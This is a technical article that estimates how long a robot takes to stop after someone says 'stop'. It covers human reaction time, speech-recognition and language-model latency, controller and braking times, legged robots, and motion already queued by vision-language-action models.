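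*Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg et al., 2025) tested this with a two-armed robot controlled by a language model. Each of 33 participants asked it to put an object on a plate, for example the spray can on the white plate, and had to say "stop" if it did something else. In two out of three trials, the researchers deliberately made the robot either pick up the wrong object (an early mistake) or put the right object on the wrong plate (a late one). On average, participants said "stop" after 5.09 s for early mistakes and 15.17 s for late ones. Nobody did so in less than 2.38 s.

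These times include more than t_h, because the clock started when the robot began to carry out the request, often several seconds before anything was visibly wrong. t_h can still be estimated roughly, because the robot's actions came at the same moments in every trial. When the robot had ordinary eyes and made a late mistake, the fastest participant spoke after 14.09 s, the average was 15.76 s and the slowest took 19.61 s. If even the fastest participant waited until the mistake was visible, the average person needed at least 1.7 s after that and the slowest at least 5.5 s. The fastest participant must also have needed some time to react, which suggests an average t_h of about 2 s. This estimate would be too high if that person guessed the mistake in advance from the direction of the robot's gaze.

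The experiment also distinguishes noticing a mistake from deciding to stop the robot. In half of the trials, the eyes on the robot's screen showed a small mirror image of whatever the robot was looking at, so the wrong plate appeared in them well before the arm moved towards it. Participants stopped the robot about a second earlier on average in these trials, and a few stopped late mistakes about ten seconds earlier than usual. Most of the others seemed to notice the wrong plate early but waited for the arm's movement to confirm it. Waiting was reasonable when the worst outcome was a can on the wrong plate. If the robot were holding a knife, people might speak sooner, but they would also have less time to decide.

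People who haven't been told to watch for mistakes may not speak to the robot at all. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, left a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional errors, such as brewing without a cup. The 49 people who used it reacted consistently to its errors, but often in ways that would not stop a robot. They laughed at 35% of the 43 errors and spoke to the robot itself after only 14%. Nobody was in danger, and the robot corrected the programmed errors itself, so people had little reason to call out. But users of a household robot will probably be more like these coffee drinkers than like the men who waited with a hand over a button.

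### When nobody says "stop"

According to Helander and colleagues, a person can fail to prevent an injury by reacting too late, or by wrongly deciding that the movement is safe and not reacting at all. The risk is the sum of the two probabilities, and a faster reaction reduces only the first.

For the second they use signal detection theory, which describes how people separate a signal from similar-looking noise. Here the signal is a dangerous movement and the noise is a safe one. A cautious person stops the robot at the slightest doubt, which prevents most injuries but causes many unnecessary stops. A more tolerant person interrupts less and misses more. The best threshold for stopping is

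β = ((1 − p)/p) × g,

where p is the proportion of movements that are dangerous. The factor g compares what is at stake in judging a safe movement with what is at stake in judging a dangerous one. A high β means that the evidence of danger has to be strong before stopping is worthwhile.

Suppose that one movement in a hundred is dangerous, and that safe and dangerous movements look fairly different, with averages three standard deviations apart. If an unnecessary stop counts as much as a missed danger, β is 99, and a person who follows the rule perfectly will miss about half of the dangerous movements. If a missed danger counts a hundred times as much as an unnecessary stop, β falls to about 1. The person then misses only 7% of the dangerous movements but also stops 7% of the safe ones, which is almost seven unnecessary stops for every dangerous movement. Real observers usually choose less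 extreme thresholds than the theory recommends, but they face the same trade-off. Helander and colleagues warn that pressure to keep a production line moving can push the threshold too high.

Social pressure can have a similar effect. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a performance in which a dancer moved close to a robot arm while an operator kept her hand over a red stop button. She pressed it when the end of the arm came near the dancer's thigh. Afterwards she said she had worried about shutting down the robot while the performer was having a great time. The decision was hard even though stopping the robot was her only job. Calling out "stop" in front of other people may be even harder.

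People sometimes fail to notice a danger at all. Fukaya also tested whether people could hear a robot start up when it was outside their field of view. They failed to respond to 30% of the starts from half a metre away and 50% from a metre and a half. The average reaction times, 0.89 s and 1.11 s, include only the starts that people responded to. At the longer distance, no allowance for reaction time, however long, would cover more than half of the starts. Few experiments deal with this directly, although *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast* set out to count missed movements as well as to measure how far the arm travelled.

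Laboratory averages are a lower bound for t_h because the subjects expected a wrong movement within seconds or minutes, knew how to respond and often had practised. Fukaya found slower reactions once people had to wait two minutes or more, even when their only task was to watch the robot. In Beauchamp's tests the arm travelled further before people stopped it in dim light, when another task needed their attention or when the movement began at the edge of their vision. Age also matters. Fukaya's older subjects, aged 64 to 75, were about as fast as the young ones when they only watched the robot, but they took 0.38 s instead of 0.31 s when they also had to read numbers aloud. Someone already talking when the robot goes wrong is in a similar position and has to break off before saying "stop".

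## How long does the software take to turn the word into a stop signal?

The software time t_s, from the end of the word to the arrival of the stop signal at the controller, can be as short as about 0.2 s or longer than 10 s. It depends mainly on which programs lie between the microphone and the controller. There are four common designs:

1. A keyword spotter detects the word and triggers the stop command directly.
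2. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a simple program searches it for "stop".
3. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a language model takes it as input and calls a stop tool.
4. A speech model takes in the audio itself and calls the stop tool.

Few researchers have timed this interval on its own. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from conversational voice assistants and need some conversion before they apply to a robot.

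### Which delays add up

In the design with a transcript and a language model,

t_s = max(t_sil, t_rec) + t_mod + t_link.

Here t_sil is the wait for silence, and t_rec is the time from the end of the word to the finished transcript. t_mod is the time the language model needs to produce the stop call, and t_link is the time the call takes to reach the controller. Only the longer of t_sil and t_rec counts, because the recogniser works while the system waits for silence.

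Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) measured this overlap in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. They compared three programs that negotiate freight prices by telephone, playing each the same recorded lines from a haulier. Two of the programs, built with the frameworks Pipecat and LiveKit, use a separate recogniser, language model and speech synthesiser. The recogniser delivered its final transcript about 0.23 s after the end of speech. In more than 99% of responses, the transcript arrived before the program had established that the caller was done, so faster speech recognition would hardly have made the programs respond sooner.

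The wait for silence is harder to shorten. In *Voice-Light*, Braun (2026) tested several ways of detecting the end of a turn on 1,673 pauses from real conversations. A simple rule based on the length of the silence recognised 95.6% of finished turns within 0.8 s, with an average wait of 0.66 s. An early version of Braun's own trained detector recognised only 12.5% of finished turns within the same limit. The finished Voice-Light system, a voice assistant that runs in a browser, combines both approaches. Its median wait was 0.502 s, measured on only 13 turns by one speaker.

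People in danger are likely to keep shouting after the first "stop". Each word restarts the silence timer, so a system that waits for silence will act only after the shouting ends. Other people's voices can cause the same delay if the microphone picks them up.

### From a spoken reply to a stop command

Developers of voice assistants usually report the time to first audio, which is the delay between the end of the user's speech and the first sound of the reply. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) divides this delay into five parts, only some of which apply to a stop command: the wait for silence, the completion of the transcript, the language model's first output, the first synthesised sound and playback.

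| Delay | Part of time to first audio? | Part of t_s? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for silence | yes | only if the design waits |
| Speech recognition | yes | if the design uses a transcript |
| Language model's first output | yes | if the design uses a language model |
| Rest of the tool call | no | if the design uses a language model |
| Speech synthesis and playback | yes | no |
| Delivery to the robot's controller | no | yes |

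Leaving out speech synthesis saves a few tenths of a second. Synthesis took about 0.22 s to produce its first sound in a voice assistant that Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built at Salesforce, and 0.44 s in Braun's.

Some of this saving is lost because a robot can't act until the tool call is complete, whereas a synthesiser can start on the first words of a reply. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and a stop call might have about 15 of them. Qiu and colleagues measured 34 ms between tokens for a mid-sized language model on their own server, so the tokens after the first would take about half a second. A faster model in the same tests produced 168 tokens per second and would need less than 0.1 s for them.

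The published parts of a delay also cannot simply be added together. In Voice-Light, the median times were 502 ms for the wait for silence, 336 ms for the language model's first word and 444 ms for the first synthesised sound. These add up to 1.28 s, but the first audio left the server after a median of 0.76 s, because Voice-Light starts preparing a reply after at most 0.16 s of silence and discards it if the user carries on talking. The median was 0.67 s when this early start succeeded and 1.51 s in the four turns where it didn't.

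Udupa and colleagues cut average latency by about as much, from 1,195 to 690 ms, by predicting endpoints. Their method does not suit a one-word command, but Braun's might. Voice-Light has to delay its early reply because talking over the user would be rude, but a robot could act on an early stop call immediately.

### A keyword spotter

Many times a second, a keyword spotter calculates how closely the latest audio matches its keyword. If the score stays above a threshold for several calculations in a row, the program sends the stop signal. It does not wait for silence, so t_s consists only of detection and delivery. Detection can begin before the word ends.

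The calculation takes almost no time. Qiu and colleagues use a similar program to detect whether anyone is speaking, and it processes 32 ms of audio in less than 1 ms on an ordinary processor. If a keyword spotter works in 32 ms steps and needs three matches in a row, detection takes about 0.1 s.

Gupta, Mamodiya and Al-Gburi (2025), in *Speech Recognition-Based Wireless Control System for Mobile Robotics*, controlled a small wheeled robot from a phone over Bluetooth and filmed it at 120 frames per second. Their abstract gives command latencies of 110 to 140 ms. These were measured from a button press on the phone until the motors responded, so they don't show the speed of the voice control. They also include the controller's reaction, so sending the command to the robot must take less time than this.

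Detection and delivery together take an estimated 0.2 s. Direct measurements of t_s for a keyword spotter on a robot are hard to find. Xiao and Cossovich, whose wheelchair-mounted arm has this kind of stop, measured t_s only in combination with the arm's braking time.

An even simpler trigger would react to any speech. The telephone programs do this when a caller interrupts them. The Pipecat program fell silent a median of 344 ms after an interruption began, which is before most people would have finished saying "stop". LiveKit took 878 ms, including the round trip to a server. But both programs also fell silent at nearly every "uh-huh", Pipecat at 26 out of 28. A robot with the same trigger would halt whenever anyone nearby spoke.

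Developers can make such programs ignore interruptions below a minimum number of words, but Popoca Moran and colleagues point out that the program would then also ignore a one-word "no". It would ignore "stop" for the same reason. Voice-Light instead lowers its volume when the user starts to speak and pauses within half a second, then resumes if the sound was only a brief acknowledgement. An explicit "stop" cancels the reply without the usual wait. A robot could similarly slow down at any voice and halt completely once it detects the word "stop".

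### A transcript and word matching

Gupta and colleagues' voice control took 320 ms with the phone 1 m from the robot and 365 ms at 10 m. The phone transcribes speech with the Vosk recogniser and then looks for command words in the text, so the method belongs to the second design, although they call it keyword spotting. They attribute 200 to 220 ms of the delay to speech recognition, which is roughly the difference between the voice and button times.

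The timed commands were "forward", "backward", "left" and "right", not "stop". It is also unclear when timing started. The paper mentions the onset of the command, but a word like "forward" can take half a second to say, so 320 ms is hard to explain unless timing started near the end of the word. If it did, t_s for this design is between 0.3 and 0.4 s, or slightly less after subtracting the motors' response time.

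To be this fast, a program has to act without waiting for silence. Many recognisers make this possible by sending partial transcripts while the person is still speaking. Qiu and colleagues' assistant displays the partial transcripts on the screen but passes only final ones to the language model. A program that only looks for "stop" can search the partial ones as well. It will sometimes halt the robot because someone said "don't stop", but that is a minor drawback.

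Other systems wait for the final transcript. In *LMPVC and Policy Bank*, Parikka and Pieters (2025) describe a voice interface for industrial robots, which they tested on a Franka Emika Panda arm. LMPVC transcribes a complete command and checks it for words such as "stop" before passing anything to a language model. With a typical wait of 0.5 to 0.7 s for silence and 0.1 s for delivery, such a stop takes 0.6 to 0.8 s.

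LMPVC is less suitable for emergencies than this suggests. It starts listening only after a wake event, such as a key press, and a key that stopped the robot directly would be faster. Parikka and Pieters describe listening, code generation and movement as successive steps of one loop, so a robot built this way needs a second listener that stays active while the arm is moving.

Word matching depends on the recogniser getting the word right. Two studies seem to disagree about short words, probably because their systems' vocabularies differ. Gupta and colleagues' system, which only has to choose between five commands, recognised one-syllable commands more accurately than longer ones. Mukherjee and colleagues at the company Hippocratic AI, who develop telephone assistants for patients, found single words especially prone to errors such as "now" for "no", but their system has to handle anything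 a patient might say. A recogniser for a robot's stop command should therefore consider as few alternatives as possible.

### A transcript and a language model

A language model makes the robot far more flexible, but every command, even a simple one, has to pass through it. Parikka and Pieters tested the language model in LMPVC with 50 ordinary requests, from rotating the arm to drawing an ellipse, and ran each one ten times. The model writes a short program for each request, which took less than 1.5 s on average for most requests and just over 4 s for the slowest successful one. These times exclude speech recognition, but they are closer to t_s than a time to first audio is, because they cover the whole program the robot needs before it can act.

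The language model ran on a single consumer graphics card, and its speed depended mostly on the length of the program. A stop needs only one line, so it would be among the fastest requests. The model was also wrong or unhelpful in 11 of the 50 cases, which is a good reason for LMPVC to handle "stop" separately.

Bajrami and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA measured how long four language models took per command in a benchmark for a humanoid robot. They ran each model through ten sessions of 100 commands, five with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one. The times in the table are from the sessions with the full history.

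| Language model | Runs on | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3:8b | local graphics card | 1.26 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-4o-mini | cloud | 4.4 s | 13.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | cloud | 4.9 s | 9.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | cloud | 5.9 s | 8.5 s |

The 95th percentile is the time that the slowest 5% of commands exceed. The benchmark used typed text and simulated sensor readings, so the figures exclude speech recognition and any wait for silence. They do cover the whole turn, including every tool call, the final written answer and any retries after the cloud service rejected a request. A stop signal could be sent well before the turn ends.

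The time this takes depends on the model's instructions. Bajrami and colleagues instructed the models to check the safety rules before every action, which meant querying the camera status, the distance to the nearest person and the battery level. Each query can add another round trip between the model and the robot. These checks make sense before a movement, but a model that also applies them to "stop" will delay the halt while it checks whether halting is safe. The instructions for a real robot should exempt the stop command from these checks.

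The fastest model, qwen3:8b, was also the least reliable. With full history, it broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 turns, while Gemini never broke them. Shortening the history cut qwen3:8b's violations to 51 but raised its median response time to 1.81 s. The same change made the cloud models faster, lowering GPT-4o-mini's median to 3.7 s and Gemini's to 4.5 s.

The telephone comparison suggests how fast a single tool call could be. Its language model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced its first output after about 0.68 s in both frameworks. Using a tool delayed the spoken reply by a further 1.0 to 1.1 s, but much of that delay comes after the call, when the model receives the tool's result and composes an answer. A robot can stop without waiting for that answer. If the software waits for 0.6 s of silence, the rest of the call takes 0.5 s and delivery takes 0.1 s, t_s would be about 1.9 s. With a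 local model that produces its first output after 0.34 s, and a silence wait of 0.5 s, t_s would be about 1.4 s.

Some robots add more steps after the language model. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* (2025), Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues connected GPT-4o to a drone and a four-legged robot through a behaviour tree, a structure that determines in regular cycles which action should run. The software also checks conditions such as the battery level before it starts an action. A stop command sent this way would have to wait for the checks and the next cycle. It would be better to send the command straight to the driver, the program that controls the robot's hardware.

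### A speech model that takes in audio directly

The telephone comparison included a speech model, OpenAI's GPT-Live, which became available to developers in September 2026. Callers waited a median of 2.44 s for its answer. This was only 0.17 s less than with Pipecat, although speech models do without a separate transcript, and the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

OpenAI advertises a response time of 0.8 s for the model, and Popoca Moran and colleagues found exactly this figure in GPT-Live's own timestamps. However, the timestamps mark positions in the audio and leave out the time the audio spends travelling. They divided the whole wait into four parts:

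- 1,082 ms from the end of speech until OpenAI's service returned the text of the last word
- 800 ms until the answer began, according to the timestamps
- 297 ms until the answer reached the computer
- 171 ms until the caller heard it

The first and third parts make up the audio's round trip, which took about 1,367 ms and varied little. The internet connection accounts for only a small part of that time, since opening a connection to the service took about 42 ms. The rest passed inside the service, and using a different connection method did not change the round-trip time.

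Most of the round trip, except the final 171 ms for playback, would also delay a robot, because its microphone has to send the audio to the same service. In responses without a tool, the second part took 600 ms, so about 2 s would pass before any tool call. GPT-Live also passes tool calls on to a text model, GPT-4.1-mini. Tools added 0.9 s to its answers. Depending on how much of that comes before the call, t_s would be between 2 and 3 s.

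In about two thirds of the responses that depended on a price or compensation check, GPT-Live began speaking a median of 0.65 s before it had the result. A robot that works this way might announce that it is stopping while it is still moving, so people nearby should not take the announcement to mean that it is safe to approach.

Running a speech model locally avoids most of the round trip. Qwen3-Omni, an open model that can also call tools, took 516 ms to get from audio to text when Qiu and colleagues ran it on a powerful data-centre graphics card without speech output. With a silence wait of 0.5 s and 0.1 s for delivery, t_s would be about 1.1 s. GPT-Live doesn't seem to need a fixed silence wait. In short test sessions without tools, it sometimes began its answer slightly before the recorded line ended, according to its timestamps, but the round trip still delayed the sound by more than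 a second.

*A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen, 2026) uses speech models to control Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest. The paper cites response times of 3.84 to 8.96 s for earlier Pepper systems and chooses speech models to reduce them, but gives no timings for its own system. A more serious weakness for stopping is that the software mutes the microphone while the robot is talking, because Pepper cannot filter its own voice out of the signal. Users can interrupt the robot by tapping the tablet, but a spoken "stop" has no effect until it has finished its sentence.

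### Why the slowest responses matter most

The table below combines these measurements to estimate t_s, using 0.1 s for delivery in every design. Each slow case uses the slowest reported value for one part of the delay and typical values for the others.

| Design | Waits for silence? | Typical t_s | Slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotter | no | 0.2 s | no measurement |
| Word matching, partial transcripts | no | 0.3–0.4 s | no measurement |
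| Word matching, final transcript | yes | 0.6–0.8 s | 2.6 s |
| Local language model | yes | 1.4–2.1 s | 3.9 s |
| Cloud language model | yes | 2–7 s | 14 s |
| Speech model | depends on the model | 1–3 s | 4.6 s |

The slow cases for word matching and the local language model come from LiveKit's end-of-turn detection. It usually took 0.58 s, but in 31% of responses it did not detect that the caller had finished and waited for its maximum of 2.5 s. The slow case for speech models is based on GPT-Live's 95th percentile.

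A safety distance has to be long enough for the slowest stop, not just the average one. Of the three cloud models Bajrami and colleagues tested, GPT-4o-mini is the fastest by median time and Gemini the slowest. At the 95th percentile the order is reversed, with Gemini at 8.5 s and GPT-4o-mini at 13.0 s, so a designer who compared only medians would choose the model that needs the longest safety distance.

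One command in twenty takes longer than 13.0 s, so that figure is not a maximum. The ten test stops that ISO 13855 requires would include none of these slow responses about 60% of the time.

Some delays can be far longer. Bajrami and colleagues' software repeats a refused request up to ten times, with pauses of up to 60 s. Caching lets a model reuse its earlier processing of the conversation. In an early session without it, Claude's response time rose from 17.6 s near the beginning to 85 s near the end. Gemini once called the stop tool hundreds of times in a row without finishing its turn. The robot would have halted at the first call, but it could no longer respond to anything else.

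Periods without commands also cause delays. The first request to Qiu and colleagues' language model took 4.3 s, compared with a usual 0.34 s. Braun's provider switches off unused machines to save money, and Voice-Light then takes 32 to 55 s to restart. Someone who shouts "stop" after watching a robot work quietly for an hour could face this delay.

Slow responses are probably more common in emergencies than in tests, because people raise their voices and repeat themselves, several may shout at once, and machinery may be running. In noise of up to 85 dB, Gupta and colleagues' adapted recogniser got 84% of commands right, so about one in six would have needed repeating.

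A missed word counts as a slow response because the person has to notice that nothing happened and repeat it. Mukherjee and colleagues reduced errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2% with an extra check that takes 0.1 s. If repeating a word takes 2 s, the errors added only about 0.05 s to the average response without the check, so the check makes the average response slower. The check is still worthwhile for a stop command because it reduces the share of people who have to shout twice from 1 in 42 to 1 in 500. A robot could avoid the extra 0.1 s by halting whenever "stop" is among the likely interpretations and running the check afterwards.

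Designers could also set a deadline by using a separate program to halt the robot if the language model has not responded within a fixed time after someone speaks. Bajrami and colleagues recommend such a program for ending endless tool calls. It would give t_s a known maximum, provided that it detects the speech. The deadline has to be longer than the model's normal response time. A limit of 2 s would rarely interrupt an ordinary request with qwen3:8b, but it would halt the robot most of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

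## How long does the robot keep moving after it receives the signal?

The software's part of the delay ends when the stop signal reaches the controller. The robot then keeps moving for the controller time t_r, until braking begins, and the braking time t_b, until it comes to rest. The controller time is usually much shorter than the braking time.

*CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test in which two humanoid robots, carrying an object together, moved another 0.48 m after receiving a stop command. They were supposed to move the object forward by 0.25 m at up to 0.5 m/s. The software sent the stop command after 0.19 m, and both controllers received it within about 14 ms, but the object ended up 0.66 m from its starting point. This was a single test, and the cause is uncertain. The robots change speed gradually, over 1.5 s, which would account for about 0.38 m of the extra travel.

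### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that run on learned models, summarises them.

| Category | How the robot stops | Power at standstill | What determines the stopping time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the control cuts the power at once | off | brakes and friction |
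| 1 | the motors slow the robot down, then the control cuts the power | off | the programmed deceleration |
| 2 | the motors slow the robot down | on | the programmed deceleration |

Category 1 and 2 stops take the same time if the programmed deceleration is the same, because they differ only after the robot has stopped. A category 0 stop is not necessarily faster. The brakes apply full force, but they take a moment to engage, and the motors no longer help slow the robot. The robot may also leave its planned path.

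The programmed deceleration can be very gentle. The software in *Self-Building Labs* (2026) has two ways to stop its xArm5, a small robot arm. An error in the controller triggers an immediate emergency stop, but an ordinary cancel command slows the arm down along its path, which may take up to 2.0 s. If a designer connects a spoken "stop" to the cancel command, a walking person can cover up to 3.2 m while the arm slows down.

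Emergency stops generally have to be category 0 or 1. Researchers often use category 2 because the robot can resume its task as soon as the person moves away.

### What manufacturers publish

If a robot brakes evenly from speed v with deceleration b, it stops in time v/b and distance v²/(2b). Halving the speed halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. A heavier payload or a more extended arm reduces b, because each joint's brake has limited torque and a load is harder to slow down the heavier it is and the further it is from the joint. Ignoring the weight of the arm itself, a load at twice the distance takes four times as long to stop from the same joint speed.

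Manufacturers publish stopping curves for several combinations of speed, payload and arm extension. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance at Emergency Stop* covers about 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum for each, and plots the worst of the three extensions. Only one joint moves at a time, and the stop signal arrives when that joint is at its highest speed. These conditions follow an annex of the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1. A separate appendix, Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open*, has curves for protective stops, so a planner has to know which kind of stop the voice system triggers.

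The published stopping time usually includes t_r. In the *i4L Robots with EtherCAT User's Manual*, for example, it runs from the start of the stop signal until all movement ends. Adding a separate controller time to such a figure counts t_r twice.

*Stopping Time and Stopping Distance*, a manual page for an arm that lifts up to 6 kg, gives values for a category 0 stop with the arm fully extended, carrying its maximum load and turning at 180° per second. The last two columns below are calculated from these values.

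| Joint | Stopping time | Angle travelled | Travel of a point 1 m from the joint | Distance a person walks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.21 s | 0.21 rad (12°) | 0.21 m | 0.34 m |
| Shoulder | 0.50 s | 0.60 rad (34°) | 0.60 m | 0.80 m |
| Elbow | 0.35 s | 0.21 rad (12°) | 0.21 m | 0.56 m |

The shoulder took longest to stop because it carries the whole arm and was moving downwards, so its brake also had to work against gravity. If the arm swung towards an approaching person, the gap between them could shrink by as much as 1.4 m before the arm stopped.

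Even these figures are not a maximum, because real tasks move several joints at once. Doosan Robotics' *Measurement Methods and Conditions* warns that this can lengthen the stopping distance. The shoulder and elbow of a Doosan arm turn about parallel axes, so the jolt from a forced stop at one joint can make the other slip. To allow for the failure of a single part, Epson adds 500 ms to the stopping time and assumes that each joint travels until it hits its mechanical limit. The extra half second adds 0.8 m to the safety distance for a walking person.

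Universal Robots measures its figures for category 1 and 2 stops on physical robots. It publishes them in spreadsheets for its older arms and in the user manuals for the newer e-Series.

### Two arms in research

The KUKA LBR iiwa arm in *Safe physical HRI* takes 0.1 s to react to a stop signal and 0.43 s to brake from 1 m/s. In that time a person walks

1.6 × (0.1 + 0.43) = 1.6 × 0.53 = 0.85 m,

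which is most of the 1.17 m separation distance for this arm. At 0.42 m/s the arm needs only 0.60 m.

The braking time t_b depends on a software setting as well as on the arm. The researchers limited the joints' deceleration to 1.5 rad/s², which stops a joint turning at 0.65 rad/s in 0.43 s. A joint turning at 1.1 rad/s would need 0.73 s. In a simulated example, however, a joint stops from 1.1 rad/s in 0.38 s, so that simulation must have used almost twice that limit. All joints slow down in proportion, so the one that needs the most time determines t_b.

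*Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes a camera system that stops a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots, when somebody comes too close. The paper calculates a separation distance of about 0.80 m, using a stopping time of 400 ms from the arm's manual, a reaction time of 28 ms and an arm speed of 0.5 m/s. The person's movement accounts for 0.69 m of that distance. In tests, the arm stopped in an average of only 60 to 77 ms.

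The paper attributes the difference to the stop category, since the 400 ms assumes a power cut and its system performs a category 2 stop. The arm's speed and extension probably matter at least as much. The system had already halved the arm's speed before anyone entered the stop zone, and the arm never fully extended during its task. The measured times are also averages, whereas ISO 13855 uses the longest stopping time.

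The design depends on the shorter stopping time. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues measure the 0.80 m from the robot's base, but the gripper can reach 0.66 m from there. If the arm is fully extended when someone crosses the boundary, only 0.14 m remains, which a walking person covers in 86 ms. A 77 ms stop is just quick enough if the camera detects the person without delay, but a 400 ms stop is far too slow. *Safe physical HRI* avoids this problem by adding the arm's 0.8 m reach to the 1.17 m whenever it measures from the base.

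For a small arm, 0.1 s for t_r and 0.4 s for t_b are reasonable working values. They are close to both the KUKA measurement and the manual's data for the slowest joint.

### Robots on wheels

A robot on three or more wheels usually stands safely without power, at least on a level floor. Its main problem is braking distance, because the whole machine is moving, not just an arm. At 1.5 m/s, a base that brakes at 1 m/s² takes 1.5 s to stop and travels 1.1 m, while a person walking towards it covers 2.4 m. At 3 m/s, the base alone would travel 4.5 m. Braking harder shortens the distance, but if the robot brakes too hard, it may tip over if it is tall, and a loose load may slide off.

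### Robots on legs

A walking humanoid falls if the control system cuts its power, because its motors must constantly correct its balance. As it falls, it can hit anyone within a distance of roughly its height. Its safe state is therefore standing still with its motors on. Machinery standards are based on the assumption that a machine without power is safe, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this mismatch the "fail-passive gap".

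The paper tentatively compares such a stop to category 1. Category 2 seems a closer match as long as the motors stay on to keep the robot upright. According to *Physical AI*, the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 allows exceptions for emergency stops when keeping the power on prevents additional hazards and the machine monitors its own standstill.

In measurements, a Unitree G1 took 0.3 to 1.0 s to come to a balanced standstill. The robot can slow down quickly while both feet are on the ground. If one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can make it fall.

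The paper calculates a worst-case response of about 1.1 s for the whole installation, from the light curtain to standstill. This appears to include only 39 ms for the wireless link. The system tolerates a delay of up to 192 ms on the link before it treats the connection as lost. With that delay, the total is about 1.27 s, in which a walking person covers 2.0 m. The researchers also cut the connection twelve times while the robot was moving. The robot stayed upright every time but took between 0.5 and 1.3 s to stop, which supports the higher figure.

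A humanoid may also be unable to stop without falling. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a program on simulated stops to estimate whether the robot could still reach a stable stance from its current position. If the chances get too low, the program triggers the stop itself, while the robot can still stop safely. This would be useful with a spoken stop, because the person who shouts can't judge whether the robot is at a bad point in its stride.

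Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a stopping program for the G1 and tested it in simulation from 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. It succeeded in 96.4% of them, so the robot fell in about one stop out of 28. Below 2 m/s it succeeded more than 94% of the time, but stopping upright became much harder somewhere between 2 and 3 m/s. Each run lasted 10 s, and the researchers watched the robot for the 6 to 8 s that remained after it came to rest. The robot therefore seems to have stopped roughly 2 to 4 s after the start of the run. This is longer than measured on the real G1, probably because many of the starting movements were more violent than walking.

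The system attempts the stop only if two separate estimates have both been favourable for the last five control steps. Otherwise, it switches the joints to damping, which lets the robot sink down with some resistance. This rule approved only 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed. It also rejected almost 10% of the stops that would have succeeded, so the robot would sometimes sink unnecessarily when someone says "stop".

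On the real robot, the team triggered 30 stops in each of five recorded movements, near the movement's most difficult moment. In the hardest movement, 28 of the 30 stops failed. For the second hardest, the paper reports a 50% failure rate but counts only one failure. The 50% is more plausible because the same movement failed 70% of the time in simulation. The three easier movements had one to three failures each. The researchers inferred these failures from the program's own estimates because they had not recorded the robot's posture.

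Four legs make balancing easier, but *Physical AI* warns that any legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-stride. The four-legged robot in *Learning Agile Navigation in Crowded Environments for Quadruped Robots* (2026) stopped when a hidden operator threw an obstacle into its path 1 m ahead. It reached its top speed of 3.0 m/s in a separate test without obstacles, so the obstacle test doesn't show that it can stop within 1 m from that speed. That would take a deceleration of 4.5 m/s² even with no reaction time.

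A standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1, is still in preparation. It will cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It was a working draft in June 2025 and has since become a committee draft, so committee members are now commenting on it. It excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places. A second part will cover complete installations.

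### Motion that is already queued

The controller may not brake as soon as someone asks the robot to stop. Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce a batch of small movements. The robot carries out some or all of the batch before it uses the next one. If "stop" reaches the model only as a new instruction, the robot first finishes the movements in the queue. This adds a delay of

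n/f,

where n is the number of movements left and f is the number the robot carries out per second.

*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments with a Franka Panda arm and simulated robots, that models worked best when they planned about one second ahead. The arm did not have to carry out the whole plan before starting on a new one. In a test where it picked cubes from a conveyor belt, making 20 movements per second, one version of the model did best with batches of 5 movements and another with batches of 15. Finishing a batch therefore takes up to 0.25 s or 0.75 s, during which a person can walk up to 0.4 m or 1.2 m. The time the model needs to compute a new batch adds to this delay.

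Robots that compute the next batch of movements while they are still moving avoid pauses between batches. The arm in *When to Switch* (2026) does this while making 30 movements per second, and it pauses only if it runs out of movements before the next batch arrives. A larger reserve of movements makes pauses rarer, but it also keeps the arm moving for longer after the model stops sending new ones. A reserve of 15 movements lasts half a second.

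A technique called real-time chunking replaces the old batch of movements as soon as a new one is ready. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, gives a reaction time of 50 to 70 ms with this technique, compared with 1 s for a robot that completes a batch of 50 movements at 50 per second. However, the technique matches the start of the new batch to the end of the old one to avoid jerks, which may also make a sudden stop more gradual.

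The new batch also has to contain a stop, and often it doesn't. *DeRail* (2026) describes a model trained specifically on the instruction "remain still". When given this instruction mid-task, the robot often kept moving. If the gripper was already close to an object, it tended to grasp it. In the training examples, a gripper near an object almost always picks it up, and the camera image seems to influence the model more than the words do. Emptying the queue does not solve this, because the model refills it with the old movement.

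A stop therefore has to act below the model, at a point every movement command must pass through. *NavGPT-3* (2026) describes such a design for a navigating robot. The last program before the motors checks a stop flag and sends only stop commands while the flag is set. Every permission to move has a version number, so movements planned before the stop remain invalid after someone clears the flag. An obstacle sensor can set the flag without waiting for the planner, and a keyword spotter could do the same.

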